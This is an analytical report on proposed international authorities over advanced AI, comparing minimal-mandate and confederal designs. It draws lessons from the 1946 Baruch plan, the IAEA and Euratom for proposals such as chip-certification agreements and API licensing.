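# International authority over advanced AI: minimal mandates and confederal arrangements

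## What an international AI authority would be, and the two models

An international AI authority would be a body that states set up and give the power to make or enforce decisions about advanced artificial intelligence, not only to advise on them. No such body exists. China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Several older organisations also run AI programmes, but none of these bodies can order a government or a company to stop training a system.

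Proposals for an international AI authority go back at least to 2013. The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, describes a treaty Wilson suggested that year, under which a panel of experts could oblige states to regulate or suspend dangerous research, including AI research. Later authors have mostly used two atomic energy bodies as models. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 but never created, would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activity in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear sites but cannot itself punish violations.

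Proposals for an international authority over advanced AI differ in how much power states would give it. Some would limit it to preventing catastrophe and leave the rest to national governments. Under others, states would share more, including revenue, emergency powers and ownership of AI development.

### What there is to govern

Training the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The specialised chips sit in large data centres, and a few companies own most of them. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the underlying data miss some owners. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia designs most of the chips. There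 are few leading developers too, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest.

An authority would therefore have few parties to deal with, at least at first. But most AI compute probably does not go to frontier systems, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit). An authority concerned only with the most dangerous training runs would deal with a fraction of the world's chips, though it might need to check the others to identify the relevant ones.

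The concentration may also fade. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many more actors could eventually train what only the richest firms can train now. Ryan Nabil, a technology-policy analyst, argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the barriers are already low, because data, algorithms and expertise are far easier to obtain than fissile material and classified nuclear knowledge. Epoch's ownership figures count against his view of the very largest systems. He is probably right about smaller and older ones, a group that keeps growing as costs fall.

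The case for acting internationally is that people can use an AI system from almost anywhere, and an accident or misuse in one country can cause damage in another. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that national regulation can protect even the country that adopts it. They add that governments hesitate to regulate when rivals may not. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a catastrophic loss of control would harm both members and non-members of any coalition. This supports wide membership but doesn't settle how broad the body's remit should be.

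### Width of remit, form of union, strength of power

A minimal mandate limits an international authority to preventing catastrophe from the most capable AI and leaves every other AI question, from copyright to facial recognition, to states. Bayer (2025), for example, describes an International AI Governance Organisation whose explicit aim is to prevent catastrophic outcomes. Another example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. The proposed agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave today's safe uses alone. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people across nearly all tasks.

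A confederal arrangement is a union by treaty in which states remain sovereign and may leave, but pool a listed set of powers in a common body that they run jointly. In a federation, by contrast, the centre governs people and firms directly and members cannot leave at will. The United States was a confederation under its Articles of Confederation and became a federation with the constitution that took effect in 1789. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists what is typical of confederations:

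- members may legally exit;
- the centre has only the authority that members delegate to it;
- members can veto many of its decisions;
- those decisions bind member governments and do not reach citizens directly;
- the centre has no independent source of money or votes;
- members do not give up authority for good.

Few real unions have all of these traits. The encyclopedia treats the European Union as a hybrid, a confederation with several federal features. The more ambitious proposals for an AI authority are similar hybrids, because some would give the common body its own revenue or let it give orders to companies.

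A body is supranational if it can bind member states, or firms within them, without each state's consent to each decision. Either model can fit this definition. For example, a single-purpose agency that decides by majority vote can be supranational, while a broad union may not be if every member holds a veto.

"Minimal" describes the scope of a body's remit and "confederal" describes how its members are joined, so one body can be both. Confederations have often rested on agreements for specific tasks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defence league of small states, for example, is a union with a very narrow remit. The two models compete only because of how proposals tend to combine scope and structure. Those that favour a narrow remit usually describe an agency with inspectors, while those that favour shared revenue or shared laboratories usually describe a union.

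Neither word indicates how strong the body's powers are. Turchin and colleagues, quoted in *International AI Institutions*, proposed a UN-backed control agency with a single task and described it as "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation deals with trust-building, technical cooperation and trade, but its powers are weak because its members decide everything by consensus and its secretariat has almost no role.

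Hooghe and Marks (2014) measured this separation in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* by dividing authority into delegation and pooling. Delegation is a grant of authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat. Pooling, in their narrower sense of the word, is joint decision-making among states, under rules that may let a majority outvote a member. They scored 72 organisations as of 2010 and found practically no correlation between delegation and pooling (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization decides by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support. In the Andean Community, the secretariat drafts laws, prepares the budget and can take a member to court, but the member states have kept their vetoes.

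Hooghe and Marks found that the broader an organisation's range of policies, the more its members delegate and the less willing they are to pool authority by accepting that they can be outvoted. They argue that a broad body touches more of domestic politics, so governments want to keep their vetoes, while its complexity makes a capable secretariat more useful. An AI union that followed this pattern would have an active staff but a slow council, while a single-task body would have a better chance of majority voting. This is only a tendency in a cross-section, and the outliers are the organisations that designers of a confederal body would most want to copy. The European Union has the most delegation in the sample, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have the most pooling.

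### Why "confederal", when few authors say it

Hardly any author of an AI proposal calls it confederal. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a campaign text whose title refers to the American atomic plan of 1946, asks for a "global, federal intergovernmental organization". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* speaks of an international project and takes as its model Intelsat, the satellite organisation that states set up by treaty and owned together. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.)

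This is probably partly because the word has a bad reputation. *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, an essay on the campaigner Rufo Guerreschi's website, presents the Articles of Confederation as inadequate, in the American states' own experience, for their economy and security, and the "true federation" that followed as the example for AI. When James Madison and Alexander Hamilton defended the new constitution, they blamed the vetoes typical of confederations for delay, intrigue and bad compromises, and wanted the central government to enforce its decisions on individuals instead of asking member states to do it.

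"Confederal" is still a useful term for sorting designs, whatever their authors call them. "Federal" would mislead, because a body that states create by treaty and may leave is not a federation. "International organisation" is too loose, since it covers everything from a postal union to the European Union. "Confederal" also links these designs to the history of confederations, whose known weaknesses, above all in money and enforcement, are the ones to look for in any AI design that resembles them. The two models can still overlap. *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* (also on Guerreschi's site) describes a "federal" body that would build and share AGI but take on only those powers that states cannot reliably exercise alone, which makes it a pooled form with a limited remit.

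### Five questions for any design

Labels settle little without the details, and five questions bring out most of them.

- What is its remit? The answer may be a purpose, such as preventing catastrophe, or a technical line, such as a compute cap: a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train one AI system. It also matters who can move the line later. In the draft treaty on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article III*, the conference of all parties may revise the annexes when a smaller executive council recommends it.
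- Does it command governments or firms? Trager and colleagues, in a proposal that *International AI Institutions* summarises, would have an international body certify whole jurisdictions, with trade barriers against those that fail. Chowdhury's proposal, in the same review, goes straight to companies and includes the power to halt the use of a model.
- Who decides, and by what vote? The choices run from unanimity through various majorities to weighted voting, in which members have unequal votes, for example by investment or economic size.
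- Where does its money come from? Most international bodies live on assessed contributions, shares of a common budget that each member government owes under an agreed scale. A levy is a charge that the common body collects in its own right. Governments can withhold the first more easily than the second.
- Can a member leave? Montesquieu, who admired confederations, wanted members to keep the right to secede. Rousseau, examining an eighteenth-century plan for peace in Europe, listed a ban on secession among the conditions for its success. AI gives the dispute an extra edge, because a state might leave with knowledge and chips that it acquired as a member.

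Scholars of international organisations have used similar checklists. Hooghe and Marks report that Koremenos and colleagues named membership, scope, flexibility, centralisation and control. Money and exit deserve separate questions here because AI proposals differ so much on them.

### The three contested powers

Three powers cause most of the disagreement over how far an authority should go.

Taxation is the power to raise money without asking each government each time. If the association for a block of flats can bill every owner, the roof gets repaired, but it may not if someone has to go door to door for donations after each leak.

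Crisis response is the power to act first and justify the action afterwards. A fire brigade, for example, may break down a door without the owner's permission. People accept this because they can usually tell whether a house is on fire and because the firefighters leave once the fire is out. With an AI authority, people could not count on being able to recognize an emergency, or on the authority standing down when it ended.

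Control of development is the power to decide who may build the most capable AI systems. An international authority could exercise it by requiring licences or capping compute, or by giving a joint project a monopoly on building these systems. Forethought has the second approach in mind.

Some of these powers could fall under either model. A body with a minimal mandate that can stop a training run already has considerable control over development, and it may also seek emergency powers. Taxation and joint ownership are harder to justify under a mandate to prevent catastrophe, and people who propose them usually have a second aim, such as sharing the benefits of AI or funding a common laboratory.

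### Where the models sit among proposed institutions

The widest survey of the field remains *International AI Institutions*, which sorts 49 proposals into seven types by function.

| Type | What it does | Common examples | Relation to the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | No authority |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum and informal norms | G7, G20, OECD | No authority |
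| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules, sometimes certifies or monitors | World Trade Organization, International Civil Aviation Organization | Borderline; depends on whether its rules bind |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Bans, licenses, inspects, tracks materials | IAEA | Core of a minimal mandate |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warns of emergencies and coordinates the reply | Financial Stability Board | Either model |
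| International joint research | Runs a common project, in some versions a monopoly | CERN, the European physics laboratory; the Atomic Development Authority | Mostly confederal |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Shares a technology, often on conditions | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's fuel bank | Mostly confederal |

Scientific panels and forums may well be useful, and an authority might grow out of one, but they make no binding decisions.

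A minimal mandate matches the table's enforcement type, perhaps with an emergency function added. The confederal model has no row in the table. The review excludes political and economic unions because authors rarely propose them for AI. Authors do propose combining enforcement, joint research and benefit-sharing in one body, but the review leaves such hybrids to further research. It also describes most proposals as too vague to assess. Proposals have since become more specific, with Scher and colleagues drafting a full agreement and Forethought attaching treaty text to its proposal.

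One practical reason to combine functions is to attract states to an enforcement body, which requires them to give something up. Ho and colleagues suggest that shared development of advanced systems, or access to them, could give states a reason to join, though they call the idea speculative. An alternative to a single body is to separate the subjects and govern each on its own terms, as ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) does with its three layers.

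Nabil opposes a broad remit, arguing that governments disagree more as a remit gets vaguer and that a general AI agency would face disputes over weapons, surveillance and economic development all at once. He cites the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. It was non-binding and dealt with one fairly specific subject, yet India and Russia were among those that voted against it, and China abstained. This argument is stronger against an agency with no defined task than against a union with a short written list of powers. But it also gives little support to a minimal mandate, because the subject of that vote was already narrow. Nabil thinks catastrophic AI risk, the one subject a minimal mandate would keep, is harder for governments to define and agree on than nuclear proliferation ever was.

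## The atomic precedent: the plans of 1946 and the agencies of 1957

Governments also struggled to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission two months later, and the American government needed a plan to present there. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*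 (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed the Atomic Development Authority (ADA).

### Why the board rejected inspection alone

The consultants began with the plan most people had in mind at the time, which was to outlaw atomic weapons, let each country run its own nuclear industry, and send international inspectors to check compliance. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

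The trouble was partly technical. A reactor that produces heat for power can also make plutonium, and most of the steps from mining ore to generating power are also steps toward a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with its material. They would also have to know as much as the engineers they were checking, because they could not search effectively for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on. The board expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind technically.

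Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human problems. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium in the form of a gas, would need 300 inspectors. These foreign inspectors would question employees of any rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. The board thought that Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone, and that good scientists would not want the dreary work of inspection. Each country's suspicion that the others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

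The board still considered inspection vital, but wanted to make it easier by changing what was legal. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector at a mine has to find out where the ore goes and what happens to it. But if only an international authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal and the inspector only has to find it.

### What the authority would have done

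This approach depended on there being a single material to control, uranium, which is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The ADA would have owned or leased every useful deposit of both metals. Its geologists would have searched the world for more, and its staff would have run the mines and refineries.

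The ADA would also have had a monopoly on the later steps towards a bomb: enriching uranium, running the reactors that make plutonium in quantity, and researching atomic explosives. The board included weapons research because it believed the authority could not tell safe work from dangerous work unless it knew more about explosives than anyone else.

Governments and companies could have done the rest under licence. The board considered it safe for them to use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, operate power stations on denatured fuel. Denatured fuel is uranium or plutonium mixed with something that makes it hard to use in a bomb. The ADA would have leased this fuel to governments, reviewed the design of each reactor, and sent engineers who could inspect while giving advice. The board estimated that a government diverting the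 fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Because only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe ones, about half of the world's atomic power would still have come from the ADA.

Denaturing was a weak point. Public discussion of it led a group of Manhattan Project scientists to meet and assess how much safety it provided, according to a press release in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). By June, the American representative had told the United Nations that the public had overestimated denaturing.

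Finally, the ADA would have spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that the authority's guards could never hold a plant against the country around it. But if one government seized the plant on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and the seizing government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The board relied on this early warning and on other countries' ability to respond, and did not propose a schedule of punishments.

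The authority's right to enter other places was fairly modest. The board suggested that if the authority suspected a violation somewhere it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government to let the authority's people in.

The board left several hard questions for later negotiation, including how to finance the ADA at the start and how to compensate mine owners. It also left open who could move the line between safe and dangerous activities as the science changed. That power might go to the member states, a United Nations organ such as the Security Council, or the ADA itself.

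The ADA is hard to classify as either a minimal mandate or a confederal arrangement. Its subject was narrow, and the board wanted every activity that did not threaten security to stay in national or private hands. But the board concluded that even this narrow aim required states to own an industry together. It also gave the authority a second task, developing the beneficial uses of atomic energy, partly because it thought capable people would not join an organisation that only did policing.

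### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept most of the board's design but slightly softened its terms on ownership. The ADA would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, its control over each uranium deposit would depend on local geology and economics, and it would interfere as little as possible with existing businesses.

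The punishments were new. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant that the ADA owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the ADA's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

He added that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

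Baruch also wanted to remove the veto in these cases. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members objects, so any of the five could have protected itself. He argued that there would be no time for long discussion, because a country that seized one of the ADA's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

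Majority votes on punishment would probably have achieved little against the countries that mattered most, because a majority that voted to punish the United States or the Soviet Union would still have had to go to war to do it. Acheson came to a similar view, writing in his memoirs that the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Russian acceptance.

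The order of events was just as contentious. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full knowledge only once the system of control was working. This condition predated Baruch. Acheson's committee had already written in its covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, and it had left the date to the American government.

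### What the Soviet Union objected to

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with his own draft treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). It put a ban on atomic weapons first, at a time when only the United States had any. Countries would have had to stop making the weapons, promise never to use them, and destroy existing stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government summary in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

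Gromyko set out his case in a speech to the UN Security Council on 14 February 1947 (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He argued that a full system of control would take a long time to work out even if the talks went well, and that countries had already banned poison gas by treaty. Meanwhile, he said, the United States was still making bombs and using them to pressure other nations. He thought the US plan was meant to preserve an American monopoly. He also refused to give up the veto, saying that doing so would mean treating the great powers as likely violators from the start.

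He also objected to common ownership. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a New Zealand press article from March 1947 on Papers Past, reports that he told the Security Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

The two sides agreed on more than these speeches suggest. Gromyko had said the previous summer that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). In February he accepted that violators should face punishment, provided the Security Council decided on it under the Charter. He even accepted that the inspection body could take some decisions by majority.

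The remaining problem was who would go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and hoped that a working system of control would follow. Proposed findings that Gromyko cabled on 19 December 1946 (Wilson Center, 1946) stated the objection to the Soviet plan, that a ban alone could neither ensure peaceful use nor protect the countries that obeyed it.

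On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the essential principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to the summary held by ICAAD. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

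### Whether the plan could have passed

Historians disagree about how much of this failure was avoidable. People who blame Baruch can point to Acheson's verdict and to the veto, which was easy for Gromyko to attack. Another explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement enough. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the risks that the other demanded. The evidence supports this at least for the Soviet side. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov as following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

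The second reading seems more convincing. Dropping the punishment clause would have removed one of Gromyko's objections, but foreigners would still have owned the mines and run the plants on Soviet territory, and the United States would still have kept its bombs in the meantime. Those terms came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report or its covering letter. A better salesman than Baruch might have kept the negotiations going longer, but he probably wouldn't have got a treaty.

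As with atomic weapons, an authority over AI would most need the cooperation of the country in the lead. If that country asks others to accept controls while it keeps its advantage, they have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had. Campaigners who now call for a "Baruch Plan for AI" have named it after a proposal that failed partly for this reason.

### The two agencies of 1957

Eleven years after Baruch's speech, states created two much weaker bodies. President Eisenhower had proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and its Statute took effect in July 1957. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed the treaty founding Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, that March.

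| | ADA, as proposed in 1946 | IAEA | Euratom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns bomb-usable material? | The ADA | States and firms | The Community, except for material for defence |
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The ADA | States and firms | States and firms |
| Who inspects? | ADA staff, largely in the course of other work | IAEA inspectors, under agreements with states | Inspectors from the European Commission, as well as the IAEA |
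| What follows a breach? | Other states respond; in Baruch's version, fixed penalties without a veto | The agency's board reports to the Security Council; it can withdraw the agency's own aid and suspend membership rights | The Commission can warn a firm, withdraw aid, put it under outside management or remove its material |

Under the IAEA, countries run their own nuclear industries and inspectors check them, which is close to the arrangement that the 1946 board had called hopeless. Euratom adopted the idea of common ownership but left operation to states and firms.

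### The IAEA in practice

Under its Statute, the IAEA promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives does not serve a military purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that the agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 greatly expanded the agency's work by requiring countries that joined without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

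Inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared, and Iraq showed the weakness of this. Iraq had joined the NPT and was receiving regular inspections. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights, and they found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site that the agency had been visiting. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and which most experts considered obsolete. Inspectors knew about this method but had stopped looking for it. The board of 1946 had worried about a different failure, in which inspectors would miss a technology that they had never heard of.

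The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Under it, a country tells the IAEA about its uranium mines, nuclear research and equipment manufacture, and gives inspectors access at short notice to places beyond its declared sites. Inspectors can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of secret work. The protocol applies only to countries that agree to it. Well over a hundred have, but the countries that cause the most concern can refuse or stop applying it.

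Better detection still leaves other governments to decide how to respond to a violation. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspicious sites, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the following day. In both cases the agency did what its Statute requires.

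Even so, the record is better than Barnard and colleagues would have predicted. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis oppose using the agency as a model for AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), yet they call its inspections extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception. They say the agency contributed significantly to reversing violations everywhere it found them except North Korea, and "thus far" in Iran, a qualification that has since proved necessary. Alliances, export controls and the cost of a bomb programme also kept countries from building weapons, and nobody can say exactly how much credit the inspectors deserve.

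### Euratom in practice

Under the Euratom Treaty, the Community owns all enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states, apart from material for defence. However, whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use it, subject to inspection and a few other duties. A power company can therefore buy and burn fuel much like any other supply. Ownership gives the Community a legal basis for controls but not physical possession of the material.

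The treaty also created a Supply Agency, with first claim on nuclear material produced in the Community and the exclusive right to sign supply contracts. Although the agency is formally the only buyer and seller, in practice companies negotiate their own deals and the agency signs them. France argued that the supply rules had lapsed, but the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. The agency's powers still have some use. In the 1990s it would approve a German utility's uranium contract only if the uranium came from outside the former Soviet Union, because it did not want Europe to depend too heavily on one source. The European courts upheld its decision.

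Unlike the IAEA, Euratom can punish firms directly. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management for breaking the safeguards rules. Many designs for an AI authority would need this kind of supranational power. But it exists among allied neighbours that share a court, and the Commission used it against a company, while nobody has tried anything similar against a hostile nuclear power.

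Euratom has never prevented its members from building bombs, and its founders did not intend it to. Its inspectors check that nuclear material is used as its holder declared. France, a founding member, tested its first bomb in 1960. Members can also leave. When Britain left Euratom and the European Union in 2020, Euratom gave up its title to the material on British territory. A common AI body that held legal title to chips or models, but left them in its members' buildings, would probably lose them in the same way if a member left.

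### Whether the analogy holds for AI

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" multiplied in 2023. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who favours such an agency, lists three main criticisms and replies to them.

The critics say governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in June 2023, found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI and thought fear of one was distracting from harms already under way. Belfield replies that the main governments agree that the most capable systems could threaten national security. He accepts that scientists have no consensus about future systems and expects tests of each new model to supply the evidence.

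Tests may well narrow the disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is, but the events of 1946 suggest that agreeing on the danger is not enough to secure international control. The American and Soviet governments both described the bomb as a threat to civilisation and still could not agree on who should disarm first. The IAEA later succeeded by asking for less and offering its members help with nuclear power, which they wanted.

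Another criticism of the atomic comparison is that AI is software. Afina and Lewis point out that bomb materials are scarce and leave measurable traces, whereas AI is general-purpose and spreads easily, especially when developers publish their models. They would take inspiration from drug regulators and the international panel of climate scientists. Belfield answers that training a frontier system is a very physical process. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He adds that many steps in making those chips each depend on one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

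These two arguments apply to different stages. Belfield is right about training, and Afina and Lewis are right about the finished model, which anyone with a copy can run on far fewer chips than training requires. An agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have to act before or during training. Belfield acknowledges that his case weakens if developers find ways to train with much less computing power or to spread the work over many sites.

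Belfield says that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful, contrary to critics who call it a failure and so a poor model. The record supports him on detection, except in Iraq, but less so on enforcement. He also notes that the NPT backs the agency, so he wants to pair an AI agency with an agreement on who may import advanced chips.

A harder test is to apply the reasoning of 1946. Barnard and colleagues thought control was feasible because uranium was indispensable and had few other uses, because any unlicensed mine would be a clear warning, and because a government that seized a plant would still need a year or more to arm itself.

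Chips are a weaker choke point than uranium. They do much ordinary commercial work, so an authority that owned all of them would run a large part of the economy. Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas an AI authority would have to keep lowering its threshold and licensing more people as training gets cheaper.

The clear warning would transfer better to AI. If states set a compute cap and registered large data centres, an unregistered one above a certain size would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not need to know its purpose. Registered centres would be harder to inspect, because the same chips can train a forbidden system or serve customers. That kind of overlap made the board distrust inspection. It is an argument for a common body that runs the largest data centres itself, or at least has engineers as good as those whose work it checks.

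Warning time is the part of the atomic plan that applies least well to AI. A government that seized a data centre could use it almost immediately, and a thief who copied a finished model would not need a data centre of that size. Spreading the sites among countries, as the ADA would have done with its plants, might deter a government from seizing one. It would not prevent an accident, because a country that loses control of a system by mistake has not weighed how its neighbours will respond.

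## Drafted designs with a minimal mandate

Proposals for an AI body limited to preventing catastrophe differ on what it may do. Some would let it only certify countries, while others would have it stop frontier AI research everywhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a treaty of its own, attributes such proposals to the weakness of existing initiatives, many of which rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

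### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues made one of the mildest proposals, an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave governments to regulate their own companies. Members would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether each country met them. It could not order a developer to stop. Any penalties would come from other members, which would refuse imports from an uncertified country if AI was used to make them. They could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

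Some existing bodies work roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Neither has much power of its own, but a country can lose flights or banking business after a bad audit or a listing.

Governments would find this fairly easy to join, because no foreign official would give orders to their companies. But nobody outside a country would inspect its individual training runs, and a regulator could meet every standard and still miss a dangerous one. The trade penalty would work best on small countries. If the United States or China failed certification, its trading partners would have to give up much of their own trade to punish it.

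States would keep full control of military AI and choose how to regulate their own companies. The proposal only partly fits a minimal mandate, though, because Trager and colleagues expected certification to reduce many kinds of harm. Its scope would also probably grow, since once exports depend on certification, governments have a reason to push for standards on whatever troubles their own industries.

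### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield also leaves the regulation of companies to national governments. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, describe how they protect the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Companies would also report their large data centres. These duties would become stricter over time. A government might first ask for a risk assessment before training, then require its approval for the run, and eventually decide whether the developer may release the model.

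An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that governments applied them. Belfield proposes building it gradually from arrangements that already existed when he wrote. Government AI safety institutes would test models together, and countries would agree on safeguards at the international AI summits. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

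A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Members would first register every such chip under a unique number, then track it from owner to owner with random audits, and later add controls to the chip itself.

Trager and colleagues treated chip controls as one sanction among several, whereas Belfield makes access to chips a main reason to join. That is a strong reason for a country that wants to train large models but can't make the hardware. It is weaker for the United States and China, the two countries with the most to regulate, because Nvidia is American and China has Huawei to design chips and SMIC to manufacture them, though China would probably still like to buy foreign chips.

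Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is 10^26 FLOP, which he took from the regulation of the time, including an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked. He expects governments to raise the threshold so that it affects only the largest developers, perhaps five to ten companies, which would keep the agency's work manageable. But training becomes more efficient over time, so each time the threshold rose, the agency would stop examining some systems it had previously thought worth checking, even if they were no safer.

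States would keep control over smaller systems and over matters such as copyright, liability and competition. But Belfield gives the agency a dual mandate like the IAEA's, so from the start it would promote research, access to AI and the sharing of benefits as well as guard against catastrophe. Countries that want those things would keep asking for more, and the agency would need their cooperation for its inspections.

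### Bayer's organisation

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would have the common body act on companies directly. She also limits its remit more strictly, leaving out privacy, bias and market regulation, which she considers important but too divisive for a global agreement. Regional groups such as the European Union could adopt more ambitious rules among themselves if these remained compatible with the common ones.

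Companies, researchers and civil society groups would sit in the organisation alongside states. States could veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement. Companies would help run the controls but could not decide alone what counts as a risk. A rapid-response unit could meet within hours. Bayer does not say who would fund the organisation.

Enforcement would work through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that let other software send requests to a model on its developer's servers. The organisation would register or license the APIs of high-risk models, perhaps under a new internet domain, .aiapi. Those who broke the rules could lose their registration or access keys, or be put on a public list of offenders. Bayer prefers this to an ordinary treaty because it does not depend on governments to punish violators.

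However, it depends on the developers. They issue the keys, so the organisation would need their help to cut off a customer. A developer that broke the rules might lose little more than its place on the register and some of its reputation. Bayer acknowledges that people could also use unregistered or cloned APIs, or run systems that never leave a company's own network.

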